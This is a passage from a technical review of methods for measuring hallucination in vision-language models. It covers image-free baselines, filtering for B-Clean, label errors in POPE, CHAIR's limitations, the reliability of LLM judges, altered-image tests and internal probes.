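| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, which leave regular patterns in the answers. More than half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". CV-Bench has 64 questions about whether a set of books or another object is closer, and the books are closer in 60 of them.

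An ordinary image-free baseline would miss the problem in VSI-Bench, because a model that has not been trained on the benchmark's text does poorly without the images. On MMMU, by contrast, training on the text barely improved Qwen2-7B's accuracy, but GPT-4o answered 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied mostly on knowledge it already had. It could also have seen the questions before, which their method would not detect.

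VLMs can pick up such patterns from ordinary training data. Brown and colleagues tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions they had generated from other videos using VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 per cent with video and almost as much without it, from 25.9 to 44.7 per cent. The higher score with video therefore doesn't show that the model's vision improved much.

### Asked to guess

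In the mirage tests, the prompts did not mention that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues also ran a version in which they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess and a reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. It did better without the added instruction in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two, a split too uneven to be due to chance.

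They infer that a model answering as if it had an image can use hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. But the instruction to guess also announced that the image was missing and asked for a reason. A model told to guess might work through the problem less carefully or withhold an answer more often. Either would lower accuracy, even if the model had no separate way of reasoning. Testing each part of the instruction separately would help identify the cause.

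Whatever the explanation, benchmark builders who screen their questions by telling a model to guess will miss some that the same model can answer without the image when it assumes one is there.

### What B-Clean removes

To remedy this, Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. It runs every model in a comparison without images, deletes each question that any of them answers correctly, then compares the models on the remaining questions with images included. In a comparison of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it deleted 75.3 per cent of MMMU-Pro, 74.3 per cent of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0 per cent of MicroVQA.

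Many of these deletions would be due to luck. Three models that guessed at random would all get a five-option question wrong with probability 0.8³, or 0.51, so the filter would delete 49 per cent of the questions. With four options, it would delete 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent. With ten models instead of three, it would delete 89 per cent of a five-option test. The earlier filters were much less sensitive to luck, as this comparison for four-option questions shows, assuming that the models guess independently.

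| Filter | Deletes a question if | Deleted by luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | at least 3 of 4 models are right more than 5 times in 10 | less than 0.01% |
| MMStar | at least 3 of 8 models are right | 32% |
| B-Clean, three models | any model is right once | 58% |

MMMU-Pro's rule instead removes too few questions, because it keeps a question that two of the four models answer correctly every time. Using repeated attempts together with B-Clean's stricter limit on how many models can answer a question would separate knowledge from luck better than either rule does.

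The models' accuracy with images fell sharply on two of the three cleaned tests.

| Test | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

After B-Clean filtering, GPT-5.1 scored below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing on MicroVQA. The filter can produce such a score even if the images don't hurt the model's performance. A model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same question might get 20 out of 100 five-option questions right by luck. B-Clean deletes those 20 and keeps the 80 that the model got wrong. When given the images, the model repeats its wrong answers and scores zero.

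The lowest expected score on a cleaned test is therefore zero, not chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent (37 of 240 questions), which would fit a model that got new, correct information from the image in about 15 per cent of the remaining questions and repeated its earlier mistakes in the rest. Cleaning also raises the share of faulty questions, because a model that knows the subject will rarely match a wrong official answer, so the filter tends to keep the question.

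Asadi and colleagues caution that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering, not as absolute measures. Even these comparisons are uncertain because so few questions remain. They report that the ranking changed on two of the three tests, but only second and third place swapped each time. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, the second- and third-place models are about five questions apart. A more solid finding is that GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full test disappeared on the cleaned version.

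Brown and colleagues compared their deletions with random ones, a control that B-Clean lacks. They deleted 54 per cent of VSI-Bench, choosing questions whose answers followed obvious patterns. For the tuned LLaVA-Video model, the gap between the scores with and without video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so it widened because of which questions they chose. On MMMU, a similar but smaller deletion had no more effect than a random one.

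### Whether a model ignores the images it receives

A high image-free score shows that the test does not require sight, but not that a model ignores images when it has them, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that it does. On MMMU-Pro, by the formula at the start of this section, images removed 54 per cent of GPT-5.1's image-free errors and 66 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's. A model that ignored images would score about the same with them as without. Given the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 68.2 per cent of the questions that no model had answered without them, which it could hardly have done from the text alone.

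A VLM with excellent vision can also have a high mirage score. If the strong backbone from the first example had a v of 90 per cent instead of 20, it would score 97 per cent with images and still score 70 per cent without them. Its mirage score would be 0.72, which is within the range that Asadi and colleagues report for leading models.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for mirages in responses that a model gives when the image is present. They ran two VLMs on the same questions with and without the image. They labelled the response with the image mirage-like if the image-free response gave the same answer in similar words, and genuine if the image-free response pointed out that the image was missing. When they paired similar questions whose responses had different labels, a linear classifier could predict the label from the model's internal state with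 the image present. Its accuracy was 57 to 75 per cent on the three benchmarks.

A second classifier used the difference between the internal states with and without the image, and reached 71 to 97 per cent. However, the label depends on whether the two responses are alike, and the researchers computed the states partly from the words of those responses. The difference between the states may therefore simply reflect the difference in wording.

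They also propose that mirages come in two kinds, one in which the model answers from the text and another in which it builds an internal picture and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the right answer a* given the question with its probability given only "What is the answer?":

index = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

For the smaller model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, meaning the question made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question made the right answer less probable, but the model still produced mirages. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that this is a sign of imagined pictures. The comparison between benchmarks is also uneven, because a multiple-choice question can raise the probability of the right answer just by listing the options.

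Their labels have the same limitation as the mirage score. If a model answers "not enlarged" about a heart both with and without the X-ray, it may have ignored the X-ray or correctly read a normal one. Testing it on a counterfactual image, here an X-ray of an enlarged heart, would distinguish the two.

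## Why errors are harder to score than in text-only models, and which methods work

To score an answer about an enlarged heart, a checker has to know what the X-ray shows. Text-only evaluation rarely needs a record of what one particular input contains. If a language model states that the Amazon flows into the Pacific, a checker can look it up and use the same fact to check any other model. But checking a VLM's caption about a woman on a bench beside two bicycles requires a list of what is in that photograph, and no such list is complete.

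A wrong answer about a picture also has more possible causes. Su and colleagues list misperception, language priors, missing background knowledge, ambiguous questions and underspecified answers. All of these except misperception can also cause errors in text-only models.

Images worsen some of the scoring problems in text-only tests and add new ones. Text-only tests contain disputed facts, and pictures add disputes about categories, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Test items of both kinds leak into training data, but with a visual item either the question or the picture can leak. With images, the record of what a picture contains is also incomplete, and the model may misperceive the picture. Automatic grading is harder too, because the grader may also need to see the picture.

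### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE takes its answers from COCO, whose annotators were supposed to mark every object of 80 kinds. Augustin and colleagues checked 137 cases in which the VLM PaliGemma reported an object that was missing from COCO's labels. Only about half were clear hallucinations. The object was in the picture in 25.5 per cent of the cases, and another 22.6 per cent were ambiguous.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled all 500 of POPE's photographs, with two people agreeing on each label.

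| POPE's answer | Object present | Object absent | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random objects | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| No, popular objects | 2.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial objects | 2.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |

COCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. They also missed people behind glass and a strip of carrot in some coleslaw.

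Only 1.7 per cent of the "no" labels were wrong overall, which is compatible with the 25.5 per cent in the PaliGemma audit. The 1.7 per cent amounts to about 77 of POPE's 4,500 questions about absent objects, and PaliGemma said yes to only 138 of the 4,500 in Neuhaus and Hein's tests. A model with good vision will say yes to many of the mislabelled objects, so bad labels make up a growing share of recorded errors as models invent fewer objects.

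The corrected labels changed the ranking of the 17 models tested. These are four of them, with F1 averaged over the three sets.

| Model | POPE | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 | 89.3% (7th) | 89.8% (16th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |

Labels that wrongly mark an object as present favour models that say yes readily. InternVL2.5-78B missed 254 of 1,500 objects under POPE's original labels but only 78 under the corrected ones. Most of the answers first counted as misses were correct or debatable. InternVL2.5-26B, which says yes more often, had only 98 misses under the original labels, so the correction helped it less.

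The change in rank still exaggerates the difference between these two models, which are about equally good at telling present objects from absent ones. On POPE's labels, d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for the DASH pictures, is 2.57 for the 26-billion-parameter model and 2.68 for the larger one. On the corrected labels, the values are 3.41 and 3.27. Once most of the misses had disappeared, F1 depended more on invented objects, and the cautious model had fewer of those.

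Bad labels can also hide hallucinations. Correcting the labels in the random set raised the count of objects hallucinated by InternVL2.5-26B from 60 to 111.

*Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) made an earlier correction, removing cases that people could not settle, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table. Labels can be more reliable. In an audit for *PVFH-Bench*, 95.3 per cent of labels for present objects and 99.1 per cent for absent objects were valid.

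### Harder pictures in DASH-B

Augustin and colleagues also built DASH-B, a harder test than POPE, from 1,341 web pictures that had misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. Two people confirmed that each picture lacked the object in question. The test adds a similar number of pictures that do contain the object.

Three open-weight models that were not used to choose DASH-B's pictures correctly rejected 96.0 per cent of absent objects on POPE, but only 48.6 per cent on DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini rejected 76.7 per cent on DASH-B. A model can therefore score well on POPE and still make frequent errors on other pictures. The DASH-B scores do not estimate how often models fail on ordinary pictures, because every picture in DASH-B had already misled two VLMs.

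The wording of the question also affects the results. Augustin and colleagues asked PaliGemma 11 versions of the question about pictures that their search had found to mislead VLMs. The model reported the absent object 71.6 per cent of the time on average, but only 31 per cent when the wording resembled a question from its training.

### What CHAIR leaves out

CHAIR also misses wrong attributes, such as a blue bus described as red, and wrong relations, such as a cup on a table described as under it.

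Researchers can correct for omissions by adding recall, the share of the listed objects that the captions mention. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (1 − CHAIRᵢ) × recall ÷ (1 − CHAIRᵢ + recall)

Suppose a photograph has eight listed objects. One caption names two of them and invents nothing, so its CHAIRᵢ is 0, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40. Another caption names six of them but also invents one, so its CHAIRᵢ is worse, at 1/7, even though its F1 is higher, at 0.80.

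Removing the fixed list is harder. The measure ALOHa (2024) matches each object in a caption to one entry in a reference list by the similarity of their text vectors. If the list omits a lamp that is in the picture, a correct mention of the lamp has no proper match. *OVFact* (2025) criticises ALOHa for depending on a complete list and proposes an open-vocabulary measure of both precision and recall. None of these measures has replaced the older ones. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) finds no standard measure of faithfulness and describes a useful control for bad labels, which is to compute CHAIR for human-written captions too.

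### Mentions that are not claims

A caption can name an object without claiming that it is there. "A bench for people to sit on" mentions people, but the bench may be empty. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected 25,497 mentions of objects from the captions of five VLMs and separated claims that an object was present from other mentions. The other mentions included purposes ("for people to sit on"), depictions ("a painting of a ship"), denials ("no cars are visible") and hedges ("possibly a remote control").

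CHAIR counted about half of the mere mentions as hallucinations. This matters little for LLaVA-1.5, which makes few of them and invents many objects, but it matters a great deal for newer models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1,000 mentions break down roughly as follows:

- 50 are mere mentions, and CHAIR counts 49 per cent of them, or 24.5;
- 950 are claims, of which 63 concern objects that COCO's labels do not include, and CHAIR counts 68 per cent of those, or 43.

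So 24.5 of the 67.5 hallucinations that CHAIR records, or 36 per cent, are not claims. Hsu and colleagues give a range of 28 to 37 per cent for the four newer models and about 2 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. The remaining 20 in the second group are not necessarily failures of CHAIR, because it also accepts any object that a human caption mentions, and some of these objects may be in the picture.

A developer could therefore lower a model's CHAIR score by training it to stop hedging, even if the model invented just as many objects. Using a language model to interpret the caption solves only part of the problem. THRONE, which does this, handled most denials correctly but counted 58 to 66 per cent of mentions of depicted objects as hallucinations.

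GPT-4o sorted the mentions using only the text. Two people relabelled 250 of them and agreed with GPT-4o on which were claims and which were mere mentions 90.9 per cent of the time on average. They agreed least about hedges, which one could also read as weak claims.

### Judges given the right answer

Many researchers use a language model, called a judge, to score the answers. A judge that reads only text cannot check a caption against a picture, but it can compare a short answer with one that people have verified. Su and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 this way for HumanSightBench, where every answer is short, such as a word or a number.

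Human checks of such judges are mostly encouraging. In PVFH-Bench, people marked 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with them 95.5 per cent of the time. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97 per cent of 200 examples. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), an auditor accepted 718 of 719 verdicts, but was one of the paper's authors and saw each verdict before deciding. A second judge, which was not given the test condition, agreed with the first in 90.2 per cent of cases.

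Judges agree with people much less when the task has no short reference answer. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) reports that its judge and human annotators agreed on 66.5 per cent of items with images, when chance would give about 50. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test built from real office work, the correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings and people's was 0.79 for written results but −0.26 for visual ones. With only 24 items of each kind, the true correlation for visual results could easily be zero, but the result gives no evidence that the judge can rank visual work.

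### Judges that see the picture

A judge model that receives the image can in principle check any caption, but it may misperceive the same things as the model it is judging. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They took good answers to questions about images and planted one error in each, such as changing a dalmatian to a labrador or adding a statue to a park. They also made harmless edits, such as paraphrases, and human annotators reviewed all the edits.

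The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. The table shows how often each kind of edit left the verdict unchanged, given as a range across the four judges.

| Method of judging | Planted error (lower is better) | Harmless edit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer | 32–44% | 43–50% |
| Score one answer on listed criteria | 25–33% | 26–43% |
| Score one answer beside a correct one | 15–22% | 17–26% |
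| Choose between two answers | 13–23% | 13–18% |
| Choose between two on listed criteria | 12–16% | 12–22% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that choosing between two answers is the most reliable method, although it is unstable when both are equally good. The second column suggests a less favourable reading, because a judge that reacted to every change in the text, error or not, would have low figures in both columns. The methods that miss the fewest planted errors also react most to harmless edits. Listing the criteria, for example, made the judges more sensitive to both.

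Giving a judge more time to reason did not reliably help. Some judges mentioned the error in their explanation but left the score unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest errors when choosing between answers, but it had written the original answers and the faulty versions, which may have given it an advantage.

VLMs used as judges may also make little use of the picture. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often VLMs and people preferred the same answer out of two. Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o's agreement only from 66.5 to 65.5 per cent on one benchmark and from 61.1 to 57.9 per cent on another. No judge's agreement fell by more than about four points.

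This is an image-free baseline for judges, and it has the same limitation as the baselines for models. People usually prefer the more informative answer, so a judge can often agree with them by comparing the text alone. Cases where the more informative answer was wrong are better evidence, and accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower in those cases than when it was right. In one example, the question asks for a park's name, which the picture does not reveal. The judge preferred an answer that invented a name, yet when asked the question directly, the same model replied that the name could not be determined. Zou and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 9.8 per cent by having the judge first correct both answers against the picture and then compare them with the corrected version.

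### Judges that read a description

A third option is to give the judge a written description of the picture. Ahmed and colleagues did this when they measured mirages before and after training with their method, TIDE. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, captioned every picture, and GPT-5.5 judged each response using the caption and the question. Two people labelled 420 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third settled disagreements.

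| Judge | Kappa | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the response and a caption | 0.628 | 95.7% | 60.4% |
| Reads only the response | 0.468 | 96.1% | 48.3% |

Kappa is agreement rescaled so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The caption helped, but about four in ten of the responses that the better judge called mirages were not mirages according to people. In a sample like this one, the true rate is roughly

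true rate = measured rate × precision ÷ recall

so a measured rate of 45 per cent would mean about 28 per cent. The same correction would not suit a model that rarely produces mirages, because precision falls when there are fewer real ones to find.

Poor captions do not seem to be the main cause. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the pictures instead of captions, it reached the same verdict on 97.9 per cent of 12,000 responses. The definition of a mirage is hard to apply. The two annotators disagreed on 13 of 140 responses to blank pictures and 46 of 140 responses to wrong pictures of the right general kind.

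People can write the descriptions instead, but this is slow. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026), describing 250 scientific charts took about 240 hours. GPT-4o then checked each model's description against the human one, and its ranking of eight VLMs had a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking by human annotators. This supports using such a judge to compare models, but the judge can still miss many individual errors.

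### Altering the picture

Changing the picture tests grounding more directly than grading a description does. Oamen and colleagues blurred single labels in their charts so that neither the label nor its surroundings revealed the text. GPT-5.2 read one blurred label, "Academic Funding", as "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the chart. It invented text for the unreadable label in 96 per cent of such cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers expressed uncertainty in 71 per cent. The two models' descriptions of the original charts had scored almost the same, at 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100.

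How an image is altered can affect the result. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues took 500 COCO training photographs and covered one object in each with a black patch. Asked whether the object was there, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly said no for 49.0 per cent of the covered objects. The rate was 94.2 per cent for the smallest Qwen2-VL model and 64.2 per cent for the largest. Training on the original photographs evidently did not prevent these errors. But if a woman and a girl are looking at a black rectangle on a table, a laptop is a reasonable guess, and a larger model may be better at guessing. Removing the object and filling in the background would be a fairer test, provided that people check the edited images.

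### Reading the model's internal state

Some detectors look for signs of hallucination inside the model as it writes. Li and colleagues trained probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on the patched photographs. The probes were right at least 94.9 per cent of the time at every stage of the model, while the model's written answers were right 80.8 per cent of the time. A method that looks only at the output cannot detect errors where the probes are right but the written answer is wrong.

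A detector can also score well just by tracking where a word falls in the caption. VLMs tend to mention prominent objects first and doubtful ones later, so invented objects cluster near the end. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors with a rule that uses only a word's position. Each was scored by how often it rated a randomly chosen invented object higher than a randomly chosen real one, where chance is 50 per cent. Averaged over six VLMs, the best detector reached 81.3 per cent and the position rule 80.5.

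The two detectors with the highest averages, SVAR and PAS, use the model's attention. Their scores fell when Chen and colleagues removed the sentences before an object, which moved it nearer to the start of the text, but changed little when they replaced those sentences with uninformative text. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93 per cent of the fall for SVAR and 98 per cent for PAS. Both detectors worked almost as well when a grey picture replaced the original. When the prompt asked for the smallest and least obvious objects first, their performance dropped almost to chance.

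The grey picture can also be used to sort hallucinations by cause. Chen and colleagues class an error as language-based if the model still predicts the invented object when given a grey picture and its own caption up to that point. Detectors that use internal signals did clearly better than simple measures of uncertainty on these errors, but not on the rest. However, the test does not isolate the backbone's own priors, because the earlier words in the caption carry information from the real picture.

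Published accuracy figures therefore need to be reported alongside the position rule's accuracy on the same model. *TruthLens* (2026) reports 93.0 per cent for one VLM on COCO. That is well above what position alone achieved on the models Chen and colleagues tested, but that VLM was not among them. Results also vary with the subject matter. HALP's probe, which predicts hallucinations before the model writes anything, had scores ranging from 86.3 per cent in one domain to 45.6 per cent, below chance, in the domain where hallucinations were most common. Probes also mistake the mere mention of an object for a claim that it is in the image. Hsu and colleagues trained probes without examples of mere mentions and set them to flag 10 per cent of real objects. In the newer models, these probes flagged 48 to 80 per cent of mere mentions.

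### The methods compared

The table includes three methods covered earlier: the image-free baseline, the comparison with the backbone, and repeated variants of a question.

| Method | What it detects | What it can confuse | Evidence on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no polling | Invented and overlooked objects | Hallucination with a habit of saying yes | Correcting the labels moved POPE's top model to tenth place |
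| Caption scoring | Invented objects in free text | Claims with mentions, and accuracy with brevity | About a third of CHAIR's hallucinations in newer models are mere mentions |
| Image-free baseline | Questions that text alone can answer | Knowledge with luck, unless corrected for chance | Good for judging a test, weak for judging whether a model uses its images |
| Altered images | Whether the answer follows a changed detail | A prior with a failure to see the change | Good if people check the edits |
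| Backbone comparison | Faults that existed before image training | Inherited faults with trouble over the prompt format | Two groups disagreed about the calibration of the same pair of models |
| Repeated variants | Answers that are right only some of the time | Unstable vision with sensitivity to wording | Exposes errors that a single try hides |
| Internal probes | Information that the output does not reflect | Invented objects with late words | A position rule nearly matches the best of seven detectors |

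Altered images and the backbone comparison are the most useful methods for finding a cause, and each can show part of what the other misses.

### One question under five conditions

Suppose a photograph shows a dining table with three chairs, and the question is "How many chairs are at the dining table?" Dining tables usually have four chairs. The first three conditions come from Ahmed and colleagues' test. The other two are an altered picture and the language model backbone by itself.

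| Condition | Input | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Right image | The photograph | 3 |
| Blank image | A black square | There is nothing to see |
| Wrong image | A photograph of a beach | There is no dining table |
| Altered image | The photograph with one chair erased | 2 |
| Backbone | "One chair is on the left of the dining table, one on the right and one at the far end." | 3 |

When the answer to a question is a number, a judge is needed only to recognise when the model declines to answer, and a person can check a sample of those cases. The tester should also make a control edit, such as erasing a vase. If that changes the model's count too, the model is reacting to traces of the editing. The wrong picture must not fit the question by chance, as Ahmed and colleagues found it did in 2 of 3,000 pairs. To study social bias, the tester would use a matched face instead of the altered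 picture.

These are the most informative patterns of answers.

| Right | Blank | Wrong | Altered | Backbone | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | declines | declines | 2 | 3 | The answer depends on the picture |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | The model reads the picture but does not register when it is missing or unrelated |
| 4 | declines | declines | 3 | 3 | The model uses the picture but counts one chair too many |
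| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | The right answer did not come from the picture, and the item may have leaked |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | The backbone's prior outweighs even a plain description |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | The usual number outweighs the picture, for a reason still to be found |

A single question can produce any of these patterns by chance, so the tester needs to ask several hundred questions, each more than once. If 20 per cent of 400 questions show a pattern, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

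The last pattern is the hardest to interpret. The error may still come from the backbone even though the backbone answered correctly, because a plain sentence is easier to use than several hundred visual tokens. Two further runs narrow down the cause. In the first, the backbone gets a description that mentions the table but not the chairs. If it guesses four, the prior existed before image training. In the second, the VLM gets the full description and no picture. If it answers three, it can overcome the prior when the evidence is clear, and the weakness is probably in how it perceives the chairs or uses that visual information. If it answers four where its backbone answered three, image training has made the model worse at using evidence, even when that evidence is text.
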